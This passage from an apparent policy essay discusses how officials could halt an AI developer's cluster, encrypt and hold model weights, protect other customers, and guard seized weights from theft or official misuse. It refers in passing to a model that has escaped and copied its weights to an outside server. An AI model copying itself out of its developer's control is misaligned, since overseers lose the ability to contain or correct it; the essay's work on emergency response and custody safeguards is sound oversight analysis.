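| Deleting the weights | Permanently removes that copy | Destroys evidence and can't be reversed |

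Officials should usually start by disconnecting the cluster from the network. Security teams often disconnect a compromised computer but leave it running, because its working memory may show what an intruder was doing. In an AI emergency, that memory might show what the model had copied and where. Someone could then stop the developer's job without interrupting anyone else's. Cutting the power makes sense if nobody can isolate the cluster quickly, but officials would have to shut down the backup generators too.

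Removing the chips is rarely worth the effort. One common Nvidia server holds eight H100s and weighs about 130 kilograms. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 12,500 of these servers, which together weigh more than 1,600 tonnes. Many newer systems are also liquid-cooled, and workers would have to drain and disconnect the cooling. Officials could probably make a cluster unusable for training by taking a few of the network switches that connect its servers. They would still need to guard the site, because individual servers could run a smaller model.

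For weights, the most promising approach is encryption, an option in the 2024 bill. Officials would encrypt the checkpoints and keep the key, so they would have no drives to transport and no extra copy to protect. They could restore access by releasing the key. Before encrypting the checkpoints, they should record a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash would later prove that nobody had tampered with the checkpoints, and it could help a hosting company find an exact copy, though not a fragment or a modified version.

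Checkpoints have to be found before they can be encrypted. An uncooperative developer could hide one, and officials might never know. The order should therefore require a senior executive to list every known copy under oath, including backups.

Authorities should wait for a court hearing before deleting weights, except perhaps when someone is actively using a copy to cause harm. Investigators may need the weights to work out how a model escaped, and the alarm may turn out to be false.

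### Other customers on the cluster

Seizures of hardware have disrupted innocent customers before. In June 2011 FBI agents entered a data center in Virginia to investigate one customer of the hosting company DigitalOne. The company said the agents took three racks of servers, and several unrelated websites went down. An AI cluster could also hold other customers' data, such as a hospital's records or another developer's unreleased model.

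Customers can lose access to their data even if officials leave the hardware where it is. After the government charged the file-sharing company Megaupload with copyright crimes in January 2012, investigators copied some of the data from its rented servers and left the machines with their owner, Carpathia Hosting. Megaupload's assets were frozen, so nobody was paying the rent. Carpathia said that storing more than 1,100 servers cost it $9,000 a day. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high school sports in Ohio, had kept his videos on Megaupload and was still asking the court for them years later.

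Investigators may also be tempted to read what they find. Federal agents investigating steroids in baseball had a warrant for ten players' drug-test records but took the results of many more. An appeals court upheld orders to return them, but some of the names had already leaked to the press.

An emergency order can reduce these problems by naming the developer's machines and accounts instead of the whole building. The cluster's owner knows which machines those are, so officials should get its help before they seal anything. If they can't separate the customers in time, other tenants should have a right to recover their data within a day or two. A team outside the investigation could sort the files and hand over only those the order covers.

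### Keeping the weights from thieves

Insurance Journal (2026) described a broad worry in Washington that adversaries may try to steal model weights. Government custody would not remove that risk. In 2016 a CIA employee stole many of the agency's hacking tools. An internal report estimated that he took up to 34 terabytes, about 34 times the size of a leading open model's weights. The report also found that the agency did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing the material a year later.

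A government drive holding weights from several companies would be a better target for thieves than any one developer. Investigators can avoid creating that target by leaving encrypted weights where they are. If they need a working copy, they should run it on machines with no outside connection, let only named people use it, and keep a log that those people can't edit.

The developer might have no remedy if the government lost the weights. Congress generally lets people sue over federal employees' negligence, but it made an exception for property that law enforcement officers are detaining. The Supreme Court read that exception broadly in *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), a case about a prisoner's missing belongings. A custody law should let developers sue when officials fail to protect their weights, which would also give the agency a financial reason to keep them secure.

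### Officials who want to use the model

Seized weights are more tempting to misuse than uranium or a failed bank's loans, because an official who has them can start using the model almost at once. In 2015 Shaun Bridges, a Secret Service agent, stole about 1,600 bitcoins that the government had seized, using a key he had kept to the digital wallet. Someone who copies a file of weights can likewise use them from anywhere.

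The greater risk is probably that an agency uses the model as a matter of policy. In February 2026 the Pentagon had to demand Claude without Anthropic's limits because Anthropic held the weights. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* cites the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic as a reason to spread power over AI beyond the executive branch. If officials had held Claude's weights in an emergency, they could have tried to retrain it to remove those limits without asking the company.

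The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* asks what would lead a government to decide that a leading AI company was too important to stay privately owned. A president could nationalize a company much more easily if the government already held its models. The government would also have a legitimate reason to want the models, which is to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. Insurance Journal reported that the White House had created a way for agencies to use models such as Mythos for this purpose.

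A ban on using seized weights, except to test for the danger that led to the seizure, would help. It would be more reliable if officials couldn't break it alone. Cryptographers can split the key to an encrypted file into five parts so that any three unlock the file and any two reveal nothing. The agency, a court, the developer, an inspector general and an outside laboratory could each hold one part. The agency and the inspector general would then need the agreement of someone outside the executive branch to unlock the weights.

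This arrangement could also delay urgent tests, so the holders would have to be available at all hours. It wouldn't help if officials had secretly copied the weights before encrypting them, but having the developer's engineers and an inspector watch the encryption would make secret copying harder.

The statute should also cover the end of custody. Officials could have 30 days to return the key or ask a judge for more time. They would then have to delete any working copies and certify the deletion under oath. If an agency used the model for its own purposes, it should have to pay the developer, and the people responsible should face criminal penalties. Without the penalties, an agency might treat the payment as an ordinary purchase.

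### The test case under a custody law

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would let officials do everything they want in the test case. The administrator could halt the training run and the internal use on the first day. If the president declared an emergency, officials could then encrypt the checkpoints and post guards at the data center. The 2025 version might not apply, because two months on 100,000 chips would cost about $288 million at the assumed price, well below the $1 billion exemption threshold. It could still apply if the developer's earlier training counted toward the total.

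With the developer refusing to cooperate, officials should first ask the cluster's owner to disconnect the developer's machines from the internet, which would stop any further copying of the weights from them. If the owner also refused, officials could enter without a warrant as long as weights still seemed to be leaving. They could then keep the developer's staff away from the machines and cut off remote logins while a judge considered a warrant by telephone.

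The developer might be using the model internally on other machines, so the warrant should cover its offices and any other cluster where it keeps a checkpoint. Officials would encrypt the checkpoints they found and let the owner's other customers keep using the cluster. They would have little reason to take the chips, because the chips would pose no danger to others once the developer's job had ended. If the developer was using all 100,000 chips and officials held them for 72 hours, the rent would come to $14.4 million. The owner might collect that under a law like the 2025 version, but under the Constitution alone the government could argue that the emergency excused it from paying.

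The 2024 bill would also cover the copy on the outside server, because it would let officials seize or encrypt any weights "designed or intended for use in frontier AI systems", whoever held them. Officials could get a warrant for the host's records, find out what the server contained and encrypt the copy, even if incomplete. If the server was in another country, they would need that country's help.
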